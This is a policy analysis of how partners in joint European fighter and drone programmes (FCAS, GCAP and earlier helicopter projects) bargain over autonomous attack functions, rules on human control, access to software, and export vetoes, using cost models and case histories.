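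The numbers in this example are invented and in millions of euros. The disputed function lets a drone attack more radars in an approved area without new approval. Partner P forbids it, so it is worth nothing to P. It is worth 150 to Q and 500 to R. Development costs 200, testing costs 90 for each country that uses the function, and each extra version of the software costs 60 in lost commonality.

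If R builds the function alone, it pays 200 + 90 + 60 = 350 and has a net gain of 150. Q would not build it alone, because it would pay the same 350 for something worth 150 to it. If Q and R share one version, they pay for development once, and the total is 200 + 180 + 60 = 440. Q might contribute 120 and R 320, which leaves Q with a net gain of 30 and R with 180.

They could also put the function into everybody's software and lock it on P's drones. This avoids a second version but adds, say, 30 for testing that the lock holds.

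| Outcome | Cost | Value to the users | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the function | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R builds it alone | 350 | 500 | 150 |
| Q and R share an addition | 440 | 650 | 210 |
| All drones carry it, locked for P | 410 | 650 | 240, less any cost to P |

The harm to P is political. Its ministers would have to explain why P's drones contain a function that P has renounced, and a later government might unlock it. If P values that harm at 20, the others can compensate P and still do better than with a separate version, but if P values it at 100, a separate version is the better choice.

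A veto over the common code alone therefore changes little, because Q and R can fall back on their shared addition, and their gain drops only from 240 to 210. The veto matters much more if P can also block the interface through which an addition would connect to the drone, because Q and R then lose the whole 210. They would be willing to offer P something worth up to 210 for its consent, perhaps a larger share of the industrial work. P's veto might therefore bring it factory jobs without making the drone any less permissive. The strictest rule prevails if P's objection is a matter of law or principle that no offer can settle.

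A good alternative outside the programme also changes the result. Suppose R values its place in the programme at 1,000 without the function, and a place in a rival programme that has the function at 900. R will stay even without the function. If the rival is worth 1,100 to R, it will leave unless it gets the function, which would raise the value of staying to 1,180. If R left, P and Q would have to cover its share of the common bill, say 300 each. P would have to dislike the function a great deal to pay that much to keep it out.

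The same reasoning can favour the strict partner. Suppose P refuses to belong to a programme that builds the function for anyone, and has a good alternative. If P left, Q and R would have to find 600 to keep a function that brings them 210, so they would do better to drop it. A good alternative strengthens whichever partner has it. Without one, P may have to accept a lock.

The model's main weakness is that nobody can reliably estimate the value of such a function before a war. R's 500 might turn out to be 50, or several thousand. The model also oversimplifies the cost of testing, because allied pilots will direct one another's drones, so P may have to pay for tests of a function it does not use.

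### Unanimity and testing costs

If every partner must agree, a cautious government can keep a function out just by delaying its answer until the engineers have to freeze the design.

Delay of this kind is common. France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, examined six joint European programmes in *La coopération européenne en matière d'armement* (2018) and found that launching them and taking the main decisions required unanimity. The seven countries buying the A400M transport aircraft signed their contract in 2003 instead of 2001 because Germany first needed parliamentary approval. When Airbus later found technical solutions that required changes to the contract, every signatory had to agree to the changes.

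Testing costs push partners towards a single rule, though not necessarily a strict one. Four countries sharing drones already need sixteen sets of tests for each update, on the earlier count, and an optional function adds to that work. It is cheapest for everybody to use the same settings. If one partner can veto permissive settings and nobody can veto strict ones, the common settings will be strict. To save money, a cautious partner with little influence could accept a looser rule than it wanted.

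### The European Defence Fund's condition

The European Union has set aside about €9.5 billion for joint defence research and development from 2021 to 2027 through the European Defence Fund. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) bars the fund from paying for work on autonomous weapons that carry out lethal "strikes against humans" unless they offer "the possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets they select and engage. The fund may still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

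In *The European Defence Fund*, a policy note for a campaign group, Turek (2024) calls this exclusion the first legally binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The European Parliament secured it by making its 2019 approval of the fund's money conditional on it, as Boulanin and colleagues recount.

The European funding condition rules out weapons that lack the *possibility* of meaningful human control. The Lieber Institute commentary on European positions overstates this by describing meaningful human control itself as a binding condition. A drone that can request a pilot's approval for each radar target, but can also attack without it, arguably offers that possibility. The condition also refers to "strikes against humans", so a company could argue that the drone is attacking a radar vehicle and not the crew inside. A stricter official could reply that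 the mode without approval is itself an excluded weapon. On the looser reading, building all the functions and locking some of them would satisfy the condition.

Enforcement begins with applicants assessing the ethics of their own project. The Commission then screens the proposal with the help of independent experts and must reject it if it is ethically unacceptable. ENAAT (2025), a European network of campaigners against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise". The experts provide a further safeguard, but they judge the proposal before the funding agreement, when nobody can yet see how easily the finished software will switch between modes.

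The condition affects only European money. The fund normally pays up to 20 per cent of the cost of a system prototype, though it may pay more for certain kinds of project, and governments or companies must pay the rest. Suppose that in the model a common prototype costs 1,000 and qualifies for a grant of 200. If Q and R put the disputed function into the common code and the Commission refuses the grant, they lose most of their gain of 240. If they pay for the function separately, they gain 210 and keep the grant, provided the Commission accepts the separation. The condition would then encourage national additions more than restraint.

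The condition has little effect on GCAP. The fund is open to EU members, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Ukraine, but not to Britain or Japan. An Italian company could apply with partners from other eligible countries, but the results must be free of control by outside states. That would be hard to promise for software that Italy shares with Britain and Japan.

A fighter built by Germany, Spain and Sweden would fit the fund much better, since all three belong to the EU. To receive money for a prototype, the countries financing it or planning to buy it would have to agree on common technical specifications, which might force them to discuss their rules on human control early. But the present fund ends in 2027, when such an aircraft would barely be past the design stage. The exclusion would apply to later work only if the EU repeated it in the next fund.

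### Pressure to allow more

A lock makes it cheaper for P to change its mind later. If P's drones already carry the disputed function, P only has to pay for its own testing before using it, which costs 90 in the model, whereas building the function alone would cost 350. If a war raised the function's value to P from nothing to 120, unlocking it would be worthwhile. A cautious government therefore has a reason to prefer a separate version, while its air force has a reason to prefer a lock.

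The speed of an opponent's weapons can also change what a government thinks it needs. Boulanin and colleagues warned in 2020 that military rivalry between the United States and China might lead the EU to revisit its demand for human control. Six years later, the German government reportedly wanted more leeway. This is consistent with the warning, though it may have other causes.

A country that needs a fighter and has no good alternative may accept functions it dislikes for fear of being left out. It may also spend its influence on other things. According to Satam, the internal German papers on GCAP warned that Germany might receive a subordinate industrial role. If German negotiators can win only a few concessions, they may choose work for the Airbus plant at Manching over a rule giving pilots two more seconds to examine a target, since no workforce lobbies for rules on human control.

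### Tiger and NH90

Two helicopter programmes offer some evidence of what partners do when they share a design and want different things from it.

France and Germany conceived the Tiger attack helicopter during the Cold War and divided the work equally. France wanted one version to attack tanks and another to support and protect its troops, while Germany had different aims. Spain and Australia joined later as buyers, and each specified another version. The four countries ended up with 185 helicopters in five versions, built on four assembly lines. The French and German helicopters have only 85 per cent in common.

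The partners gave each army its own incomplete version of the Tiger instead of building one with only the features both armies wanted. Defense Industry Daily's *Eurocopter’s EC665 Tiger HAD Helicopters* says that the gaps in these first two versions severely limited the helicopter's flexibility and exports. France changed its requirements in 2003 and ordered a more capable version, but could not convert its three oldest machines. A government that leaves a function out of its drones could face the same difficulty if it later changes its policy.

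The NH90 transport and naval helicopter is a better test, because its partners did have a veto. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands managed it through a NATO agency that decided by unanimity. After about fifteen years of talks, they started development in 1992 without agreeing on a common helicopter. The NH90 now exists in 22 versions and 60 standards, which shows that unanimity does not always lead to the smallest common design, in this case a plain helicopter with few options. The four governments seem to have used their vetoes more to protect their own requirements than to remove one another's.

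The audit court's findings on other programmes show a wider range of results:

| Programme | How the partners handled their differences | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Five versions for four countries | Four assembly lines for 185 helicopters |
| NH90 | 22 versions, 60 standards | About 15 years of talks before development |
| FREMM frigate | French and Italian ships with some shared equipment | About three years' delay while the navies compared needs |
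| A400M | One basic aircraft with optional equipment | First delivery about four years late; €2 billion more for development |
| Aster missile | One agreed specification | Production about 10 per cent cheaper than for a national missile |

The table does not show that multiple versions caused all the problems. France and Germany planned to buy 427 Tigers but ordered 139, partly because the money ran out and the threat from Soviet tanks disappeared. The many versions made a short production run even more expensive. The A400M had a common design but still ran into serious difficulties, largely because of a poor initial estimate.

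Sharing the development costs of the A400M, Tiger and NH90 also saved France more than €8 billion, which its partners paid. By the end of 2016, thirteen countries had ordered 531 NH90s. A government may reasonably accept 22 versions of the helicopter if its only alternative is to pay for the whole helicopter alone.

Counting versions of finished helicopters also leaves out the partners who disagreed so much that they parted. France tried to build a combat aircraft with its neighbours in the 1980s and armoured vehicles with them in the 1990s. Both attempts failed, and it developed the Rafale fighter, the Leclerc tank and an infantry carrier alone.

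### A nuclear version of the FCAS fighter

The FCAS partners discussed a national addition that would let the fighter carry French nuclear weapons. France needed this capability, but Germany did not want to be involved in building a nuclear-capable fighter, so the addition raised a question of principle as well as equipment.

Defense-Aerospace's *Defense Ministers Agree to Resolve FCAS Work‑Share Dispute by December* (August 2025) described a compromise under study, in which France would have sole authority over a nuclear version while Germany and Spain handled the standard ones. Officials called this "parallel clearance". Engineers would have had to keep the relevant software blocks separate, because the data for nuclear certification had to stay under French control. Germany also wanted wording that protected it from direct involvement.

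The account comes from one trade site and relies on unnamed sources. Its claim that German law blocks direct support for any nuclear role also seems too broad, since German aircraft have long been assigned to carry American nuclear weapons for NATO. But if the account is broadly right, Germany was prepared to let a partner have a capability that Germany would not build or operate itself. It asked for separation instead of a veto, and a government with doubts about autonomous attacks could do the same.

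France wanted to fly the aircraft from a carrier, which was harder to accommodate. Carrier landings require a hook, stronger landing gear and protection against corrosion, and Airbus engineers complained about the extra weight. Defense-Aerospace reported that the ministries had to choose a design soon because nobody could add the reinforcement later. Germany and Spain would have had to either accept some of that weight in their own aircraft or pay for a different airframe.

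The German parliamentarian Volker Mayer-Lay proposed the second course in December 2025. Under his plan, France would build its own fighter, Germany and Spain would build another with new partners, and the two aircraft could still share a data cloud. AFP's *German MP urges split with France on fighter jet project* (2025) noted that two aircraft would cost significantly more than the joint programme, which makes this the most expensive form of the lost commonality in the model.

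### Can helicopters tell us about autonomy?

Shared software pushes partners towards the strictest rules only up to a point. The Tiger and NH90 helicopters show that partners with different needs will pay even a high price for different versions. Software should make separate versions easier, because copying a finished module costs almost nothing, whereas another helicopter version may need its own parts and its own place on an assembly line. On this evidence, the claim that all partners end up with the strictest partner's requirements looks weaker for software than for aircraft structures.

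But the helicopter partners disagreed about which equipment was useful. Germany had no moral objection to the equipment on a French Tiger. It might well object to a French or British drone that chose which people to attack, particularly if German companies had written the code. The helicopters are therefore not evidence of how a government behaves when it believes its partners should not have a function at all.

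Helicopters of different versions can also fly side by side without taking orders from one another. Escort drones will exchange tasks and data, so P's forces may help one of R's drones use the function that P forbids. This gives P a reason to care about what is on R's drones, a reason Germany never had with the Tiger.

The two French requirements for FCAS are a more useful guide because they show two kinds of difference. Some rules on human control, such as the list of permitted targets, the time after which an approval expires and the number of people who must agree, are like the nuclear requirement because engineers can keep them in a separate block of software. Others are like the carrier requirement because they involve the size of the antenna, the quality of the camera and the layout of the cockpit, which affect every aircraft and are expensive to change late. Partners are most likely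 to end up with a single rule on these structural matters, and how strict it is will depend on who was present when the engineers fixed the design.

### What German entry into GCAP would show

Fiott (2026) attributes the end of the joint FCAS fighter to industrial rivalry, disputes over technology transfer and weak governance. The partners never reached a design in which one country wanted an autonomous function and another forbade it, so the case does not show whether shared software pushes every partner towards the strictest rules.

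The collapse does fit one part of the model. Dassault has built fighters alone for decades, so France had an alternative to the joint project and less reason to compromise. But France used that strength in a dispute over who would run the project, so the collapse doesn't show how France would have bargained over a drone's freedom to attack.

German entry into GCAP could be a better test, since Germany and Britain start from different standards. The possible results would point in different directions:

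| Result after Germany joined | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Every member's drones lost a planned function because Germany objected | The strictest partner sets the rule |
| Every drone carried the function, and Germany locked it | Partners build everything and lock some of it |
| Only some members' drones contained the function | Partners share a core and add to it |
| Germany accepted the function and used it | The programme loosened Germany's rule |

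Germany would have much to offer GCAP. *Germany welcome in GCAP, but new Leonardo boss warns about timing* (Kington, 2026) reports that Lorenzo Mariani, who runs Leonardo, named extra cash and know-how as the advantages of a new partner. Germany may also have an alternative in a partnership with Sweden and Spain. Under the model, both its contributions and this alternative would strengthen a German demand on human control.

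The later Germany joins, the less it can change, and Großwald's *Signal No. 181 · GCAP* (2026) reported in November that Germany's defence minister wanted a quick answer on the terms of entry. If Germany joined late and changed nothing, that would not refute the claim, because the claim concerns partners that can veto, and a newcomer that has to accept a nearly finished drone has no effective veto.

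If Germany stayed out, the result would be hard to interpret, because its government might reject GCAP over jobs, cost or the timetable and still mention human control in the press release. If Germany joined, outsiders would need to know the earlier requirements, which are secret. Parliamentary debates might reveal some of them, since German approval of the A400M contract took long enough to delay the signature.

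Japan, which already has a guideline for the design stage, may provide an earlier test of whether the strictest rule spreads. Suppose Japanese officials require a live picture before each attack and British officials do not. If British drones carry the camera but can fire without using it, Japan will have influenced the equipment but not the British rule. If British drones also cannot fire without the picture, Japan's stricter rule will apply to both countries.

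## Who can read and change the software on board?

A country can rely on a rule on human control only as far as it can check and change the software that applies it. For example, the GCAP partners might agree that no armed drone will fire before it has sent someone a live picture of the target. Japanese pilots could see whether the picture arrives, but not whether another part of the software could release the weapon without it, for instance in a self-defence mode. To find out, Japan would need engineers who can read the code or test it thoroughly. If they found such a path, Japan would also need a way to close it.

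Officials speak of software sovereignty, "operational sovereignty" or "freedom of modification". These phrases can cover four powers, and a country may have one without the others.

| Power | What it allows | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | Engineers can look for any way the drone might fire without the required approval | An exception survives because no test happened to trigger it |
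| Change the code | The country can correct a fault or tighten a limit when it chooses | It has to wait for a company or partner with other priorities |
| Approve a release | The country can keep an update off its aircraft until its own staff have examined it | A routine update changes what the drone does when its link fails |
| Operate without outside support | The air force can keep flying if a supplier stops helping | The rule stays in force, but the aircraft gradually becomes unusable |

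Source code is the text programmers write, which a compiler turns into instructions for the aircraft's computers. Testing can partly replace reading it. If engineers cut a drone's link in 300 simulated attacks and it holds fire every time, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail to hold fire in no more than about one case in a hundred. But this confidence applies only to conditions like those they simulated. If the drone ignores a lost link only when a missile is approaching in the same second, the tests may never reveal it. An engineer reading the source code of a short permission checker could find that exception in an afternoon.

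The country must also know that the code it has read is the code on the aircraft. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that someone could tamper with a compiler so that it inserted a backdoor into a program whose source code looked clean. One precaution is to compile the code independently, with trusted tools, and compare the result with the manufacturer's file. For a neural network trained to recognise objects in images, engineers would also need the training images and their labels, because the surrounding code reveals little about what the network has learned.

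The power to approve software releases is more modest than the power to read or change the code, and it is probably undervalued. A country with only this power can still refuse to load an update, but it then goes without the update's security fixes, so it cannot refuse for long.

### Britain, Israel and the F-35

Britain's dispute with the United States over the F-35, then usually called the Joint Strike Fighter, involved several of these powers. In March 2006 Paul Drayson, Britain's minister for defence procurement, threatened to cancel a $21 billion order unless British forces received full access to the aircraft's critical computer codes. The Washington Times (2006) reported that without that access the aircraft would effectively stay under American control and could be "switched off" without warning.

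Drayson put the demand to Congress on 14 March in broader terms. He and Australian officials said their countries would not sign up for the next phase without guaranteed access to the technology they needed to operate and sustain their aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. The broader demand left more room for compromise, because a country might be able to operate and sustain an aircraft without reading all its code.

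On 26 May, President George Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced an agreement that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the aircraft, and that both governments would protect its sensitive technologies. Their officials were still working out the details, the journalist Graham Warwick reported. FlightGlobal noted that Britain particularly wanted to make urgent upgrades based on operating experience.

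On 12 December 2006 Drayson signed the agreement on producing, supporting and further developing the aircraft, and said he had received "the necessary assurances". The British ministry defined operational sovereignty as control over the essential aspects of the aircraft, so that Britain could operate it whenever it chose throughout the aircraft's life. The definition covers use and support but does not mention the source code. The dispute reopened in late 2009, when American officials said no partner would receive the code, and British MPs still regarded technology transfer as unresolved in 2010.

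Since then, the shared laboratory in the United States has given British specialists substantial control over their mission data, but not over the main code.

Israel has put its own electronic warfare equipment, command system and weapons on its F-35s, and has a dedicated test aircraft. Some Israeli software runs on top of the American core software and exchanges data with it through an interface, so Israel can add functions without rewriting the core. Few other customers have had both the political influence and the electronics industry to obtain such terms.

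Even Israel's arrangement would not guarantee that the aircraft follows a rule on human control. Software added on top of the core can block an attack only if the core needs its approval to release a weapon. If the core can send a release command directly to the weapon, the added software can only advise the pilot. A country negotiating for the right to add software should therefore ask where in the chain of commands that software would sit.

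European worries about American support revived in March 2025 after Washington suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for Ukraine. Politicians asked whether the F-35 contained a "kill switch" that would let the United States disable it remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied this, and no public evidence of such a switch has emerged. Portugal's defence minister nevertheless cast doubt on buying the aircraft. The more plausible danger is that an air force's F-35s would gradually become less useful if it no longer received spare parts, software updates and help with mission data.

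Losing a supplier's support affects human control rules and aircraft readiness differently. A drone without updates keeps its last settings, so a ban on firing without approval would remain in force. But if the enemy changed its camouflage and the target-recognition software began to confuse buses with launchers, the owner would have to ground the drone, restrict it or use it with a known fault, because only the supplier could retrain the software.

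### Sealed components in FCAS

Dassault's quarrel with Airbus over who was in charge of the FCAS fighter was also about who would own and see the technical knowledge. Dassault wanted the project's leader to share little intellectual property, according to ECFR's *The trouble with FCAS*, a think tank commentary. Germany wanted the partners to share knowledge, partly to get better at building fighters. French officials suspected Germany of trying to acquire French know-how, while people in Berlin complained privately that France wanted Germany to pay for a French aircraft. The commentary's author is an unpaid member of an Airbus working group on responsible technology in FCAS, but reports both sides' suspicions.

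Contracts for joint projects usually distinguish *background* knowledge, which a company brings with it, from *foreground* knowledge, which the project creates. Partners can share the foreground while each company keeps its own background. A partner may then receive some components as "black boxes", with documented inputs and outputs but no access to their inner workings.

Dassault had a strong commercial reason to protect its background knowledge. In 2021 Trappier, its chief executive, asked French senators what would protect the company if it handed over its know-how and the programme then ended. Work on the joint fighter ended five years later, and Airbus may now help to build a competitor.

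Whether a sealed component weakens human control depends on what it does. Germany could accept one that moved the tail surfaces, but a sealed mission computer would be much harder to accept. If that computer turned a pilot's approval into a release command, German reviewers would have to trust Dassault's account of how it did so.

The partners could have opened to each other only the software between the pilot's decision and the weapon. That would include the permission checker, the instructions for a lost link and the part of the display that shows the target. Germany would not have learned fighter design from this code, and Dassault would have given away much less than Airbus wanted. Engineers have to separate the code early, though, because once they mix flight control and weapon release in one program, they cannot easily show a partner only one of the two.

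The German parliament had a say because it controlled the money. It approved the budget for the technology phase in June 2021, while the companies were still negotiating their contracts. According to minutes of the FCAS Forum from that October, parliament was to receive an update once the contracts were final, and the definition of intellectual property rights was a detail that needed examination. The budget committee also kept the right to decide later on money for the prototype phase.

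A parliament can use such conditions to demand better terms, but "adequate access to intellectual property" would leave much to the interpretation of the companies' lawyers. A condition that engineers could check would be more useful. For example, the committee could withhold production money until German engineers had compiled the weapon-release code themselves and traced what it does when the link fails.

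### Freedom of modification in GCAP

Japan and Italy, two of the three GCAP members, have long-standing complaints about American secrecy. When Japan developed its F-2 fighter from the American F-16, the United States withheld the flight control code and Japanese engineers had to write their own. In 2018 Japan rejected a Lockheed Martin proposal for a hybrid of the F-22 and F-35 because the company would have disclosed too little technology. Italian officials and companies resented the black boxes in the F-35. *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK* (Marrone, 2025), a study for an Italian institute of international affairs, describes both countries' complaints.

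The partners promised one another "freedom of action" and "freedom of modification". Marrone takes the two together to mean that each country has "full operational and technological sovereignty on the core platform". The Institute of Geoeconomics' *What the trilateral fighter jet program means for Japan* describes freedom of modification as Japan's ability to make repairs and updates on its own judgement.

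In December 2022 the Japanese government committed to developing the aircraft jointly "while ensuring freedom of modification and interoperability with the allied country", according to Japan's defence ministry. The ally is the United States, so Japan wants to be free to modify the aircraft while keeping it compatible with American forces.

A year later, the three governments put "national sovereignty and freedom of action" into the preamble of their treaty, but the treaty does not mention freedom of modification. Article 5 requires each member to support the transfer of information generated within GCAP to the others "to the maximum extent possible", with due regard to its legal obligations and national security interests. A member could therefore withhold some code on security grounds. The article covers only information generated within the programme, so a British company might argue that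 it excludes a module the company had written for an earlier aircraft.

In a March 2025 reply to a parliamentary report, reprinted in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025), the British government said the companies' joint teams would develop joint intellectual property. It said this industrial partnership supported "our individual and collective Freedom of Action and Freedom of Modification". Collective freedom would let Britain, Italy and Japan change the aircraft together without asking Washington. To enforce a rule that its partners do not share, a country would need individual freedom, which would let Italy, for example, change its own aircraft without asking London.

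GCAP's industrial structure makes it harder for each partner to change the software independently. In February 2024 Richard Berthon, the British official in charge of future combat air, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the prime contractor would have a single design authority. A design authority is the organisation responsible for the design and for judging whether a change is safe. Berthon said the Eurofighter programme had lacked one on its industrial side, which left four countries pulling in different directions. Leonardo has since described the joint company as the design authority for the life of the product, according to Japan.co.jp (2026).

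Suppose Japan changes how its drones respond to a lost link. If the joint company has to certify the change, Japan depends on engineers in three countries who also have other work to do. If Japan certifies it alone, it needs staff who understand the whole design well enough to know what else the change might affect. Certifying alone gives Japan more freedom, but it has to keep those specialists for decades, even in years when it changes very little.

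Berthon compared GCAP's open architecture to an iPhone's operating system, into which suppliers could plug new capabilities. iPhone developers can add functions, but Apple controls the operating system and any changes to it. An open interface likewise lets a partner add a national permission checker, but does not by itself let the partner read the software that the checker is supposed to restrict.

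The same hearing showed how an update could change a rule on human control. Berthon said people were needed for the use of force because the aircraft would fight in a contested environment, and that it should not rely "at this point" on an algorithm alone, which leaves room for a later change. Tony Osborne of *Aviation Week* told a UK Parliament committee that the aircraft's design should make successive upgrades easier. If the British government changed its mind about the human role, it might need new software and new tests rather than a new aircraft.

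Italy has complained publicly that Britain is not sharing enough technology. In April 2025 its defence minister, Crosetto, called on Britain to bring down the "barriers of selfishness". He said Italy had removed its own completely and Japan had almost done so. In January 2026 he told Kington (2026) that nothing had changed, that the British "don't want to do it", and that withholding technology from allies was "madness". He had ordered Leonardo to share its technology, hoping others would follow.

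Forces News pointed out that Crosetto's 2025 complaint did not specify what Britain was holding back. It could equally have been software, stealth materials or engine parts. Crosetto was also bargaining for Italian industry and faced criticism at home, where the forecast cost of developing the aircraft had risen from €6 billion to €18.6 billion. The complaints are good evidence that Italy considers the sharing inadequate, but not that it lacks the code it needs to enforce its rules.

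According to Marrone, the partners' companies will handle some technologies separately to preserve each country's freedom of action and modification, while Italy needs extensive sharing for the same purpose. These approaches may conflict. Britain might argue that keeping a module to itself protects British freedom, while Italy could object that it cannot modify a module it has never seen. The partners could settle this by listing which software each member may read, compile and change.

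Germany would need to be on that list from the start. Marrone expected any new member to join as a junior partner with limited decision-making power, and tied the two freedoms to the three founding countries. Equal representation on the steering committee would not guarantee access to code. Germany could win a good share of the factory work and still be unable to inspect the drone software that determines when an approval has expired.

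### American suppliers

GCAP depends less on the United States than the F-35 does, but it is unlikely to avoid American technology entirely. Its Italian engine company, Avio Aero, belongs to the American firm GE Aerospace. Chips, cloud services and autonomy software have more to do with human control than an engine does, and each creates a different kind of dependence.

American companies design many of the fast chips that run trained recognisers. A chip already on board will keep working even if the US government objects, and an air force can store spares. The partners also depend, less visibly, on the chip maker's software, which converts a trained network into a form the chip can run. A new version may round numbers differently and so change the recogniser's scores. If a vehicle's score fell from 81 per cent to 79, and a national profile referred everything below 80 to a person, the drone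 would start referring that vehicle even though nobody had changed the profile. The partners should therefore keep the conversion software fixed for each release and repeat the tests whenever they replace it.

Cloud services matter mostly on the ground, where engineers use them to train recognisers and store test results. A 2018 American law can oblige American providers to hand over data they control, even when the servers are abroad. Customers can reduce this risk by running the service in their own buildings. In 2025 the company that manages the German armed forces' computers ordered such a cloud from Google, isolated from outside networks. If a provider withdrew its service, drones in flight would still follow their profiles, but a country that had stored its only copies of training pictures and test records there might be unable to approve the next release.

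Autonomy software affects the human role most directly. A European government might buy a package already used on American escort drones to save years of development. The supplier would probably keep the source code, and American export rules could limit who saw it. The buyer could still put its own permission checker between the package and the weapon. The buyer would then need to read all of the checker's code, but not the package's.

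This protects a ban on firing without approval, but not the quality of the approval. The package controls when the pilot is warned about a launcher. If it withholds the warning until a detection is nearly certain, the pilot may have three seconds to decide instead of ten, and no checker can restore the lost time. A state that buys such a package should therefore put the timing of warnings into the contract and measure it after every update. It should also ask the supplier to deposit the code and build tools with a third party, which would release them if support ended. The deposit would help only if the state had engineers who could use the code and tools and the American government allowed the transfer.

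### When a partner loosens a limit

If every country could modify the software freely, each could enforce its own rule on human control, but each could also remove a limit that the others had relied on.

Suppose that in 2041 Italy lets British pilots direct its drones near towns because the British display always shows a live picture of the target. During a war, Britain changes the display software so that the picture appears only when a pilot asks for it, which saves a few seconds. Britain is free to modify its software, as the partners intended, but this change breaks the condition on which Italy lent its drones, and Italian officials may not know about it.

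An Italian veto over British software would prevent this, but Britain would no longer be free to change its own software. A veto could also block added safeguards. If Germany later wanted to require a second confirmation before each attack, a partner that disliked the delay could block the change.

Signed releases offer a way to control who can change what. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The aircraft's computers would refuse to load software without the right signatures, so the choice of signatories determines who has power:

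| Signatures required | Effect |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer only | The owner cannot load its own changes |
| Owner only | The owner is free to change the software, and partners have no protection |
| Manufacturer and owner | The owner can refuse a release but cannot make one alone |
| All partner governments | Each partner can block the others' changes |

None of these choices both gives the owner freedom and protects its partners. A better arrangement would separate the right to load software from the right to use it in joint attacks. Britain alone would sign the software for British aircraft. Before accepting an attack order, an Italian drone would check whether the British fighter's software release was on a list approved in Rome. If not, the drone would reject attack orders near towns but continue to share its sensor data.

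Britain could then change its display whenever it liked, but it would lose the use of some Italian drones until Italy had examined the change, so it would have a reason to warn Italy early. The arrangement protects mainly against oversights, since a government that controls its own aircraft could make them report a false software version. The partners would also need a way to replace the signature method, because cryptography that is safe in 2035 may not be safe for the whole life of the aircraft.

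Advance notice of changes would make refusals less common. The update notices proposed earlier for legal reviewers could also go to the officials who approve foreign releases, sixty days ahead for ordinary changes and a few hours ahead in a war. Each notice could describe the effect of a change without revealing the code, for example "pilots may now approve an attack without opening the picture". The GCAP members could probably adopt this rule without amending their treaty, through one of the further arrangements it already provides for. Some governments would be tempted not to report a change that revealed a weakness, so the duty to notify should at least cover every change that affects the approval of attacks, the handling of lost links or the power to stop an attack.

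Shared test records would let the partners check whether the notice was accurate. Each country would run the same scenarios after changing its software and attach the results to a digital fingerprint of the exact release, so that old results couldn't be mistaken for new ones. If each of the three GCAP members also kept its previous release in service, the partners would have to test 36 cases instead of the nine counted earlier. They would probably have to limit how many old versions could take part in joint attacks.

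The partners could also agree that a few functions can be changed only with everyone's consent. The abort signal suggested earlier should work on every drone, every aircraft should report its software version accurately, and no aircraft should be able to erase the record of who approved what. Each country would remain free to set its own targets, distances and approval times. Germany could ask for such a short list of protected functions in its accession talks, along with the right to compile the code that implements them.

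## What happens when a partner wants to export the aircraft?

An export brings in an air force that had no part in the partners' agreement on human control. Suppose GCAP's escort drones have a function that lets them attack several radars on a single human approval. Japan keeps the function locked on its own drones but accepts it on British and Italian ones because it knows those countries' rules. Britain then sells twelve drones to a country that has never published a rule on autonomy. The buyer receives code that Japan helped to pay for, but has made no commitment to Japan about how it will use the function.

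A buyer with stricter rules than the partners has the opposite problem, because its drones may lack the equipment that those rules require.

The partners will probably export the aircraft despite these problems. Foreign orders spread the cost of development, and the preamble to the GCAP treaty calls exports important for the programme's economic and political success.

### Who has to agree to a sale?

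Each country licenses military exports from its own territory. The partner that assembles and sells a joint aircraft needs a licence from its own government, but the other partners also license the parts they send to the assembly line. Germany, for example, can license a wing or a piece of software on the condition that Britain does not pass it on to a third country without German consent, so a partner can block a sale even when it is not the seller.

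All six partner governments have joined the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. It requires a state to refuse an export if there is an "overriding risk" that the buyer will use the weapons for serious violations of the law of armed conflict. EU rules refer to a "clear risk", according to *Arming International Crimes* (2026), a report on German exports to Israel by the human rights group ECCHR. Britain has its own licensing criteria.

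These tests concern how the buyer is likely to behave. An official could treat poor supervision of drones as part of the risk, but neither test requires officials to consider who must approve an attack.

### Eurofighters for Saudi Arabia and Turkey

Germany, Britain, Italy and Spain could each veto a Eurofighter sale, and Germany had blocked one to Saudi Arabia since 2018, according to AFP's *Germany ready to sell Eurofighter jets to Saudi Arabia* (2024). Saudi Arabia already had 72 of the jets and Britain wanted to sell it 48 more, DW reported. Germany blocked the sale in response to the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul and to the Saudi role in Yemen's civil war.

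In July 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz still ruled out selling Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia in the near future. The three parties in the German government had agreed not to arm countries involved in the Yemen war, as Bloomberg's *Germany Signals It May Lift Veto on Eurofighter Sale to Saudi* reports.

The German foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, announced the change on 7 January 2024 during a visit to Israel. Scholz supported it the next day, according to Defense News' *German leaders abandon blockade of Eurofighter sale to Saudi Arabia* (2024). Germany had refused the jets partly because Saudi Arabia was fighting the Houthis in Yemen, but that conflict became a reason to allow the sale after Saudi forces helped to intercept Houthi missiles fired at Israel. A German government spokesman said the Saudis had used Eurofighters to do so.

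Tran (2024), in *Germany, Eurofighter and Saudi Arabia*, gave the reported value of the blocked order as £10 billion and noted that Saudi Arabia had become interested in the French Rafale. The proven loss is smaller than £10 billion, since a delayed customer may still buy, but Britain waited more than five years while a competitor pursued the same customer.

Saudi interest in the Rafale also shows a limit to any veto. Germany could keep its own parts out of the war in Yemen, but it could not stop Saudi Arabia from buying a different fighter. Similarly, if a partner blocked a drone sale over human control, the buyer might choose a rival drone with fewer safeguards. The veto would not have put a person in control of the buyer's attacks, but the partner would have avoided helping with something it considered wrong, which may be reason enough to block the sale.

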